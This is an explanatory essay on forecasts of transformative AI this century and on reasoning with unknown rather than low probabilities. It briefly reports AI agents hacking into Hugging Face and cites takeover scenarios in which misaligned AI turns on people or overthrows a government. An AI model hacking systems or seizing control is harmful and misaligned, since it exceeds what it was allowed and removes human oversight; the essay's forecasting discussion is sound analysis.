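# Transformative AI this century: deciding and communicating when the probability is unknown

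## What does it mean to say that transformative AI may arrive this century?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as farming or industrialisation did. Researchers, forecasters and the companies that build AI disagree about when it will come, and nobody has a method for estimating the probability that the others would have to accept. Serious forecasts made in 2026 allow for dates from the coming year to well into the next century. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology, and some arises because people use the same terms, especially "AGI", for different things and because readers often treat a single year as if it were the full range of possible dates.

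### Transformative AI, AGI and neighbouring terms

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It applies the term to AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change. They could perform, at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive such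 a change.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while most related terms describe abilities. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary between authors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of fields. "High-level machine intelligence", the term in surveys of AI researchers, has changed meaning. In Karnofsky's 2016 account, it meant AI that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues discuss, it means machines that outperform people at every task, a much higher standard. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick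 Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the least restrictive of these terms. Anything that counted as AGI would probably qualify, but so might a much narrower system, such as one that speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. Conversely, a very able system may take time to change anything. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who could get an entry-level job anywhere but lacks the experience to run a large company. Ord estimated that it would take anywhere from six months to twenty years to become competent at a senior level, depending on the job.

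Ord also uses a different threshold for "transformative". In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord counts AI as transformative once it could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because most plans to prepare for AI have to produce results before that point. A forecast that uses Ord's definition is therefore about a somewhat different event from one that uses Karnofsky's.

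### Possibility, date and catastrophe

People who say that transformative AI "may arrive this century" may mean only that it is possible. Karnofsky argued for this possibility by pointing out that two transitions of the required size have happened in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300 or so, and that people brought both about largely by applying intelligence to new technologies. This history is a reason not to dismiss a third transition as unprecedented, but it doesn't show when one would happen.

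A claim about when transformative AI may arrive needs a deadline and a probability. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036. Karnofsky called that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. Someone can accept the possibility and still reject the date. Karnofsky quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who allowed that some AI might one day "turn evil", perhaps in hundreds or thousands of years, but saw no productive way to work on a problem so far away.

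Whether arrival ends in catastrophe is a further matter with its own probability. The two combine by multiplication:

P(arrival by a date, followed by catastrophe) = P(arrival by that date) × P(catastrophe, given arrival by that date)

Someone can therefore be nearly sure that transformative AI is coming and still think disaster unlikely, or think its arrival improbable and still fear it greatly. The final term also depends on what people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, compared two scenarios in which superintelligence arrives in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that highly capable AIs would turn on people. If the United States and China agreed to a verified deal to slow development, so that superintelligence arrived in 2040 after a decade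 of safety work, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

In a November 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nothing slowed development. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his separate estimate of a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Multiplying the two to get 1 in 6 would be a mistake, because the 50% covers the whole course of a race, however long it lasts, and not specifically the case where superintelligence arrives within a year.

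Newspapers make the same mistake more crudely. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported a change in Kokotajlo's forecasts of when AI would reach certain abilities, but its headline described an expert who "delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

### Reading one forecast

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, or as a percentage. Someone with a credence of 0.27 in an event considers it about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 27 of every 100 balls are red. AI forecasters commonly use "timeline" to mean how a person's credence is spread over the dates at which some stated level of AI might arrive. The credences for all the dates, plus the credence that it never arrives, must add up to 1.

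Kokotajlo's timeline, as Ord reported it in March 2026, is an example. It is a probability distribution over when an AI system will arrive that is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive ...", which the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI. Ord divided the distribution by American presidential terms.

| Period | Credence that it arrives in this period | Credence that it has arrived by the end |
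|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later, or never | 24% | |

The curve peaks in 2028, making that the mode, or single most likely year, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the system would exist by then. The median, the date with half the probability on either side, falls in 2030. The table is consistent with that. The running total is 28% by January 2029, so reaching half takes another 22 of the 35 percentage points in the next four-year term. If those 35 points were spread evenly, the median would fall in the middle of 2031. Because the curve is already declining, more of them fall early in the term and the median comes sooner.

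The mode and median differ because the distribution is lopsided. AI that does not yet exist cannot arrive before today, but it can be delayed almost without limit, so the distribution has a long tail of later dates. The 80% interval extends into that tail because it runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, leaving a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one. Kokotajlo's interval in March began in 2027 and ended some time after 2050. Although he is famous for expecting AI very soon, he gave roughly a quarter of the probability to 2037 or later.

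Reporters have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They explained in a later note that 2027 had been their most likely year, or mode, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 when the scenario came out to December 2030 by January 2026, a delay of two to three years. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median, as the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

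A statement about "this century" gives the probability someone assigns to transformative AI arriving by the end of 2100, which is one point on a curve of cumulative probability over time. Around 2021, Karnofsky put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, and the forecaster Eli Lifland roughly agreed at the time. The 2100 figure leaves about a one-in-three chance that transformative AI comes later or never, and by itself it doesn't show whether the likely dates are in the 2030s or the 2090s.

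### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed a good deal since March. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his group's median dates for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, putting Kokotajlo's own median around the middle of 2029. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

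Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded on 10 November by forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think this milestone is likely in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, the event in the March distribution, will arrive by the end of 2027. Eight months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 27% chance over a longer period.

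The comparison is inexact because in August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Before then, its authors had not agreed on whether to assume this. A forecast made on this assumption is closer to an estimate of how soon transformative AI could arrive than of when it will. A reader who expects governments to intervene can accept all of the group's figures and still expect it to arrive later.

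In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to the step between the two milestones. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines usually doubt that automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. Progress in other fields may have to wait for data that can only be collected in the real world. On that view, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be remarkable but would not settle when transformative AI will arrive.

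*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation, published on 27 November, between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, long a leading proponent of later dates. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. Ord repeated the median to Wiblin in July and added that arrival within nine months could not be ruled out.

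On Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit and revise predictions, the average expected wait for AGI fell from roughly 50 years to roughly 5 over about five years. In early 2026, the most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues could find was from 2023. In that survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of people presenting at the leading conferences, and the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. According to the RAND report, heads of the leading laboratories expect AGI much sooner, in one to four years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a new country of highly intelligent people would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

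| Forecaster | What is to arrive | Forecast | When made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 | Reported March 2026 | Forethought |
| AI Futures Project authors | The same, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | 35% to 65% by end of 2027 | November 2026 | Tadepalli |
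| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nothing slows development | 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | AIs more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 | Patel |
| Toby Ord | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years ahead | March 2026; median repeated in July | Forethought |
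| Metaculus community | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 5 years ahead | Reported early 2026 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Leaders of AI laboratories | AGI | 1 to 4 years ahead | Reported early 2026 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 | Forethought |

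Almost every row describes a different event, and only some of the forecasts are conditional, so averaging the dates would produce a number with no clear meaning. How much to trust any of these forecasts is a separate question.

### How the wording moves the date

Answers to the 2023 survey depended heavily on which question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked about both high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour. The median forecast was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, a difference of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues read full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, few occupations would seem likely to stay beyond them for another two generations. Much of the gap probably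 arises because people respond differently to the word "tasks" than to the idea of whole occupations disappearing.

By the 2047 figure, the typical researcher expected the event well before 2100, but by the 2116 figure, the same community put the chance of it happening this century below 50%.

The wording of the question also affected forecasts more than a year of new developments did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both shifts are large, but they are smaller than the gap between the answers to the two questions. Sarma and colleagues note that even when the definition stays the same, changing how the question is framed can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

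The choice of milestone matters more to forecasters who expect a long gap between one milestone and the next. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was mid-2028. This is the stage at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at nearly everything was only about a year later, because Kokotajlo expects automated research to make the remaining progress fast. Ord thinks experience on the job may take years to acquire, so AI could show a striking ability long before it transforms the economy. Two people could therefore agree on when AI will write all of a company's software but disagree by a decade about later milestones.

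### From "this century or not" to "which years"

Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by the summer of 2026 the leading models could complete software engineering tasks that take a human professional a full day, and that by Anthropic's account its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. An AI system had also disproved a famous geometry conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, if METR is right, the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. But the models' abilities are uneven. Wiblin describes them struggling with messy work in the physical and social world, and reports on trials in which AI managers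 run a real café and shop and have to deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI that can beat any game on the Steam video game store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Some people think we have already passed the AGI threshold. In February 2026, *Nature* published an argument that the best current systems should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar a little higher but agrees that the matter is now debatable, and compares it to hikers climbing into a cloud. They can all see from the valley that the path goes through the cloud, but the mist thickens so gradually that they cannot agree on when they enter it. The concept of AGI was useful for planning when the threshold was far away, but it is less useful now that the threshold is near. This is one reason to prefer forecasts of transformative AI, which is defined by changes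 that people would find hard to miss.

The older dispute was about whether transformative AI would arrive this century at all. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "long timelines" used to mean no sign of AGI within 30 years, if it came this century. Many people who defend long timelines today expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. Individual forecasts have moved in the same direction. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Erdil's went from 2045 for the automation of remote work to 2040 for full automation. Patel's median had been 2032 for AI that learns on the job as readily as a person. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writes that Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030 after METR's report, and also found many sceptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated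 it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that most people had expected slower progress. When Kokotajlo and Erdil met in November, they agreed that the difference between 20% and somewhat over 50% was not huge, and that society needs a plan in either case.

Whether transformative AI will arrive this century gets less attention than it used to, but the question is still open. Ord's 80% interval for its arrival extends 100 years ahead, to about 2126, and leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. Since the century ends before 2126, Ord gives more than a 10% chance that transformative AI does not arrive this century, while also holding that it might arrive within a year.

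## How does an unknown probability differ from a low one?

A lottery ticket has a low probability of winning, and the organisers can calculate exactly how low because they know how many combinations exist and draw the numbers at random. Anyone who calls a probability low is claiming that sort of knowledge. A probability is unknown when the evidence is not enough to determine a figure, so the true one could be low or high. Saying that nobody knows how likely transformative AI is to arrive this century therefore does not mean that it is unlikely.

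The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished an unknown probability from a low one. In his *General Theory*, he called it foolish to give great weight to very uncertain matters when forming expectations. According to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), he added in a footnote that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

### Risk that can be measured and uncertainty that cannot

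The best-known version of the distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) described two ways of arriving at a numerical probability. People can calculate it for games of chance. A perfect die has six equal faces, so it would be absurd to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find the chance of a six. Nobody can calculate the chance of a house fire this way, so insurers count how many similar buildings have burned. In another of Knight's examples, a champagne producer can't tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or materials.

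Both methods need cases that are alike. Throws of a die are almost exactly alike, but buildings vary more, which is why Knight thought nobody would confidently assign a "real" chance to a particular building burning on a particular day. He added that many business hazards could not be grouped into statistics at all. He reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

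Neither method applies to the arrival of transformative AI. It has no symmetry like a die's, and the only past changes of the required size are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those two differ from each other, and from AI, far more than one wooden house differs from another.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) limits Knightian uncertainty to unpredictability that we have no reliable way to quantify, even with a probability distribution. He argues that the weather probably doesn't qualify. The atmosphere is chaotic, but forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities: it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announce a 30% chance. Nobody can check forecasts of transformative AI this way, because it arrives at most once.

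*Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) illustrates the difference with roulette. Someone playing a fair wheel doesn't know where the ball will stop but does know how often each number comes up in the long run. If the player instead faces ten doors, each leading to a differently weighted wheel, they don't know which wheel they will play or where the ball will stop. AI forecasters are in the second position, and they also don't know how many doors there are.

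### How much evidence stands behind a number

In *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, Keynes observed that new evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but always gives us a more substantial basis for judging it. He called the amount of evidence the weight of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The other may be biased, and nobody has seen it tossed. A person might reasonably give both coins a 50% chance of heads, but only the first figure is based on experience, while the second reflects the lack of any reason to favour either side.

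An example by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that ignorance comes in different forms. Someone has to judge which player will win each of three tennis matches. In the first, the judge knows the players are evenly matched. In the second, the judge has never heard of either player. In the third, the judge has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which. The judge gives each player a 50% chance of winning in all three matches. Yet one reliable tip would barely change the judge's mind about the even match, while it would make the judge nearly certain about the lopsided one.

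Some of the disagreement about AI resembles the lopsided match. Tadepalli doubts that automated AI research would soon transform other fields. Someone who can't decide whether that doubt is right may give a middling probability to transformative AI arriving by 2030, but would raise or lower it a lot on learning the answer.

Weight is hard to measure. One proposal is to let a person give a range of probabilities and treat a narrower range as a sign of more evidence. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends a measure of this type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty: if two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range stays wide even though the evidence has grown. A good deal of evidence about AI now exists, but much of it conflicts, so a wide range of dates does not mean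 that nobody has studied the question.

### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that the difference affects what people choose. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of the following bets pays the same prize.

| Bet | Marbles that win | Chance of winning |
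|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Blue | Between 0 and 60 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 30 and 90 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

When people choose between a bet on red and a bet on blue, many choose red. When they choose between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "blue or yellow", many of the same people choose "blue or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose probability they know.

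No single assignment of probabilities can explain both choices if people only want to maximise their expected winnings. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, blue and yellow, choosing red over blue requires r > b. Choosing "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r and contradicts the first condition.

One response is that these people are making a mistake. Another is that they have no single probability for blue, and that a set of probability assignments describes their beliefs better. The set contains every assignment that the evidence allows. For this urn, each assignment gives red 1/3, blue some value from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest. Philosophers sometimes picture the set as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. When new evidence comes in, every member revises that opinion by the ordinary rules of probability, and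 the revised opinions form the new set.

The committee's full set of probabilities contains more information than the lowest and highest figures for each colour. Blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but every member agrees that "blue or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, because a member who gives blue a lower probability gives yellow a correspondingly higher one. Given this set, the common choices make sense for anyone who dislikes depending on which member is right.

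Many experiments have found this pattern, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites others in which it was rarer than people usually suppose. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the pattern by suggesting that people suspect whoever is offering the bet of rigging the urn. That suspicion is often sensible in real life, and it can be described with ordinary probabilities. The experiments therefore don't prove that people hold sets of probabilities. Ellsberg's problem does show that someone who prefers the known chances both times without this suspicion can't be maximising expected winnings with a single probability.

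### Two people who say 10%, and one who won't

Suppose someone asks a seed merchant and a gardener how likely the next seed of a rare plant is to sprout. The merchant has records of 1,000 seeds, of which 100 sprouted. The gardener has planted ten, of which one sprouted. Both answer 10%.

Statisticians describe opinions like these with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads a person's credence over all the possible rates of success. In the simplest reading, a is the number of successes so far and b the number of failures. The merchant's opinion is Beta(100, 900) and the gardener's is Beta(1, 9). The credence that the next seed will sprout is the mean of the distribution:

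a / (a + b) = 100/1,000 = 1/10 = 10%

The merchant and the gardener both give the next seed a 10% chance of sprouting, so a ticket that pays $100 if it sprouts is worth $10 to each of them, assuming they care only about the average payout. But the merchant is 80% confident that the sprouting rate is between about 9% and 11%, while the gardener's 80% range is about 1% to 23%.

If the next seed sprouts, which adds one to a, the merchant's probability rises to 101/1,001, or 10.1%, and the gardener's to 2/11, or 18%. If the next ten seeds all fail instead, the merchant's falls to 9.9% and the gardener's to 5%. Philosophers call the merchant's credence more resilient because the same evidence changes it less.

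A visitor who knows nothing about the plant gives the probability as "somewhere from 1% to 50%". This is a set of probabilities, and the visitor has not said that 25.5%, the middle of the range, is any better than the rest. How much new evidence changes the range depends on how firmly the visitor holds each figure in it. Suppose each is held as though it rested on ten seeds, like the gardener's. One success then moves the range to between 10% and 55%. If the merchant handed over all 1,000 records, the range would shrink to between 9.9% and 10.4%, and the visitor and the merchant would almost agree.

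| | Merchant | Gardener | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next seed sprouts | 10% | 10% | 1% to 50% |
| After one success | 10.1% | 18% | 10% to 55% |
| After ten failures instead | 9.9% | 5% | 0.5% to 25% |
| Most they would pay for a $100 ticket | $10 | $10 | $1 |
| Least they would accept for issuing one | $10 | $10 | $50 |

The last two rows follow a standard way of reading sets of probabilities as betting behaviour. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a person has a highest price for buying a bet and a lowest price for selling it, rather than one fair price. The visitor will buy the ticket for $1 or less, since even the committee member with the lowest estimate thinks it is worth that much. At $20 the visitor will neither buy nor sell, while the merchant and the gardener would both gladly sell.

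The merchant and the gardener agree on the value of a bet on a single seed, but not on bets that depend on several. If a ticket paid $100 when both of the next two seeds sprouted, the merchant would value it at $1.01 and the gardener at $1.82, because the gardener would take the first seed sprouting as good evidence that the second will too.

The merchant and the gardener also put very different values on research. Suppose tickets cost $12 each, so neither would buy one, but both can watch one trial seed before deciding. The trial is worthless to the merchant, who will refuse the tickets whatever happens. The gardener sees a 10% chance that the seed sprouts, which would make each ticket worth $18.18, or $6.18 more than it costs. The trial is therefore worth about 62 cents per ticket to the gardener, or $62 if 100 tickets are for sale.

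There is no large sample of cases from which to derive a beta distribution for the arrival of transformative AI. We can still ask how resilient a forecaster's credence is, meaning how little it changes as new evidence comes in. Between March and November 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved a good deal of probability to earlier dates. Part of the shift came from a change in their assumptions, but credences that move this far in eight months are more like estimates based on little evidence than estimates based on a large sample.

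A fragile credence can also be one that its holder expects to fall. By the laws of probability, a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences that the person might hold after learning more, each weighted by its likelihood. Someone at 10% might think it 90% likely that careful study would bring the figure down to 1%, and 10% likely that study would raise it to 91%:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

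This person will probably end up reassured. Adopting the 1% in advance would still be an error, because it ignores the smaller chance of a much larger change in the other direction.

### Why "negligible" is a strong claim

People who call a possibility negligible usually have an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. They were writing about scientific reports that put the chance of some disaster at, for example, one in a billion. Such a report, they pointed out, gives the probability of the disaster on the condition that the report's own reasoning is sound. With X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is:

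P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the probability of an event at one in a million. The reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and would give the event a 5% chance if it did. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

The total is about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. If the stated figure had been 10%, the same doubts would have lowered it only to 9.95%, so the correction matters when the stated figure is extreme.

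A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get drug doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. A sample of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of their statistical results, though most were rounding or copying errors.

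Errors in an argument's arithmetic are less worrying than flaws in its model of the case or in the theory behind the model. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which supplies additional heat, and checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the omission.

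Some physicists had wondered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A key analysis in the safety report used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far greater than the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but if the Earth had been destroyed, no one would be here to observe it. They repaired the argument and got an even lower estimate, so the accelerator was apparently safe despite the flaw. In the formula, the size of the correction depends as much on P(X | not A), the probability one would fall back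 on without the argument, as on the chance of a flaw.

The formula holds for any event, including the arrival of transformative AI by 2100. In an example with invented figures, a sceptic's argument implies a 1% chance of arrival, an enthusiast's argument implies 99%, and each argument has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. The table shows how each conclusion changes under two different fallback probabilities.

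| Chance of arrival by 2100 according to the argument | Total if the fallback is 50% | Total if the fallback is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 80.2% |

Doubt about the argument moves both people's estimates towards the fallback. With a fallback of 50%, each estimate moves by 9.8 percentage points. With a fallback of 5%, the sceptic's estimate hardly changes and the enthusiast's falls by nearly 19 points. Model error is therefore a reason to distrust figures close to 0 or 1, but not a general reason to think that transformative AI is likely. Someone with good grounds for a low fallback can keep a fairly low overall probability.

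Justifying a negligible probability is much harder than justifying a fairly low one. If "negligible" means less than one in a thousand by 2100, a sceptic who would fall back to 5% if their argument were unsound has to be more than 98% sure that it is sound. If they would fall back to 50%, they have to be more than 99.8% sure. Few arguments about what engineers will fail to do over the next 74 years deserve that much confidence. An enthusiast who says that arrival this century is 99.9% certain has the same burden, and must rule out war, regulation, economic collapse and unforeseen technical barriers as well as errors of reasoning.

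Several independent arguments can support a low probability better than one. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments for safety. Their theories implied that any such black holes would decay. If that was wrong, the black holes should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that was wrong too, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars ruled out rapid growth. A sceptic about AI can also combine arguments. If two arguments each imply a probability of 1%, and each has an independent 20% chance of failure, both fail only 4% of the time. Assuming a probability of 50% when every argument fails, the total drops from 10.8% with one argument to about 3% with two. This requires the arguments to be independent. Two that both assume no major new discovery in AI would fail together if someone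 made one.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty might just as well lower a probability as raise it. They agree for middling probabilities, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room below it, so practically any alternative is higher. They also apply their method to their own correction. Suppose a report gives a figure of one in a billion, and they would raise it to one in a million. A reader who thought there was a 90% chance that this correction was mistaken should still raise the figure to about one in ten million.

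Arrival and catastrophe need separate treatment here too. A person who dismisses catastrophe because transformative AI won't arrive this century is relying entirely on the argument about arrival. If that argument fails, they may have no view about what would happen after arrival. When both probabilities are unknown, their product is more uncertain, in relative terms, than either. If the evidence allowed anything from 20% to 90% for arrival, and anything from 1% to 50% for catastrophe given arrival, in any combination, the chance of both would be between 0.2% and 45%.

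### Can every uncertainty be expressed as a credence?

Many Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, think that Knight's second category is empty. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the case in a series of posts on Knightian uncertainty. Soares accepts most of the practical advice that comes with the idea, including that people should expect surprises, admit that their credences are imprecise, widen their error bars, and, in complicated situations, expect that the correct hypothesis has not occurred to them. But Soares argues that a careful Bayesian already does all of this using ordinary probability.

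A Bayesian can average over uncertainty about a probability to get a single probability. In Cuzzolin's example of the ten doors, if five of the wheels stop on red 90% of the time and five 10% of the time, and the player picks a door at random, the chance of red is 50%. If the player doesn't know how many wheels there are of each kind, a Bayesian assigns credences to the possible numbers and averages again. Knight conceded something close to this when he wrote that a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would in practice, if he had to bet, have to act as though the chances were equal. A Bayesian can also represent the weight of evidence by how far a credence would move in response to new facts. The merchant and the gardener both hold precise credences, but the credences differ in this resilience.

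Defenders of sets of probabilities accept that last point but deny that it is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that resilience gives no reason to prefer a single bet on a coin known to be fair over one on an untested coin. If that preference is reasonable, the Bayesian account is missing something. A Bayesian can answer that the preference is unreasonable, and from there the two sides tend to repeat themselves.

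The case for calling a probability unknown is stronger when ignorance doesn't pick out any particular number. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a stranger pulling a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste from a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nothing here suggests 50%, as the two sides of a coin would. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that declining to give a number in such a case can reflect a clear judgement that the evidence would make any number arbitrary.

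The same arbitrariness arises with AI timelines. Suppose someone knows only that transformative AI will take between 10 and 100 years, and wants the probability that it will take less than 20. Treating every length of wait as equally likely gives 10/90, or 11%. But the person could instead consider the speed of progress, measured as the share of the distance remaining today that is covered each year. That speed lies between 1% and 10%, and arrival within 20 years requires more than 5%. Treating every speed as equally likely gives 5/9, or 56%. Both calculations start from the same ignorance, but their answers differ by a factor of five. A set of probabilities can contain both. The usual Bayesian response, which Jon Williamson has defended, is that choosing one description over another already expresses some evidence. That is often true, but the forecaster then needs to say what the evidence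 is.

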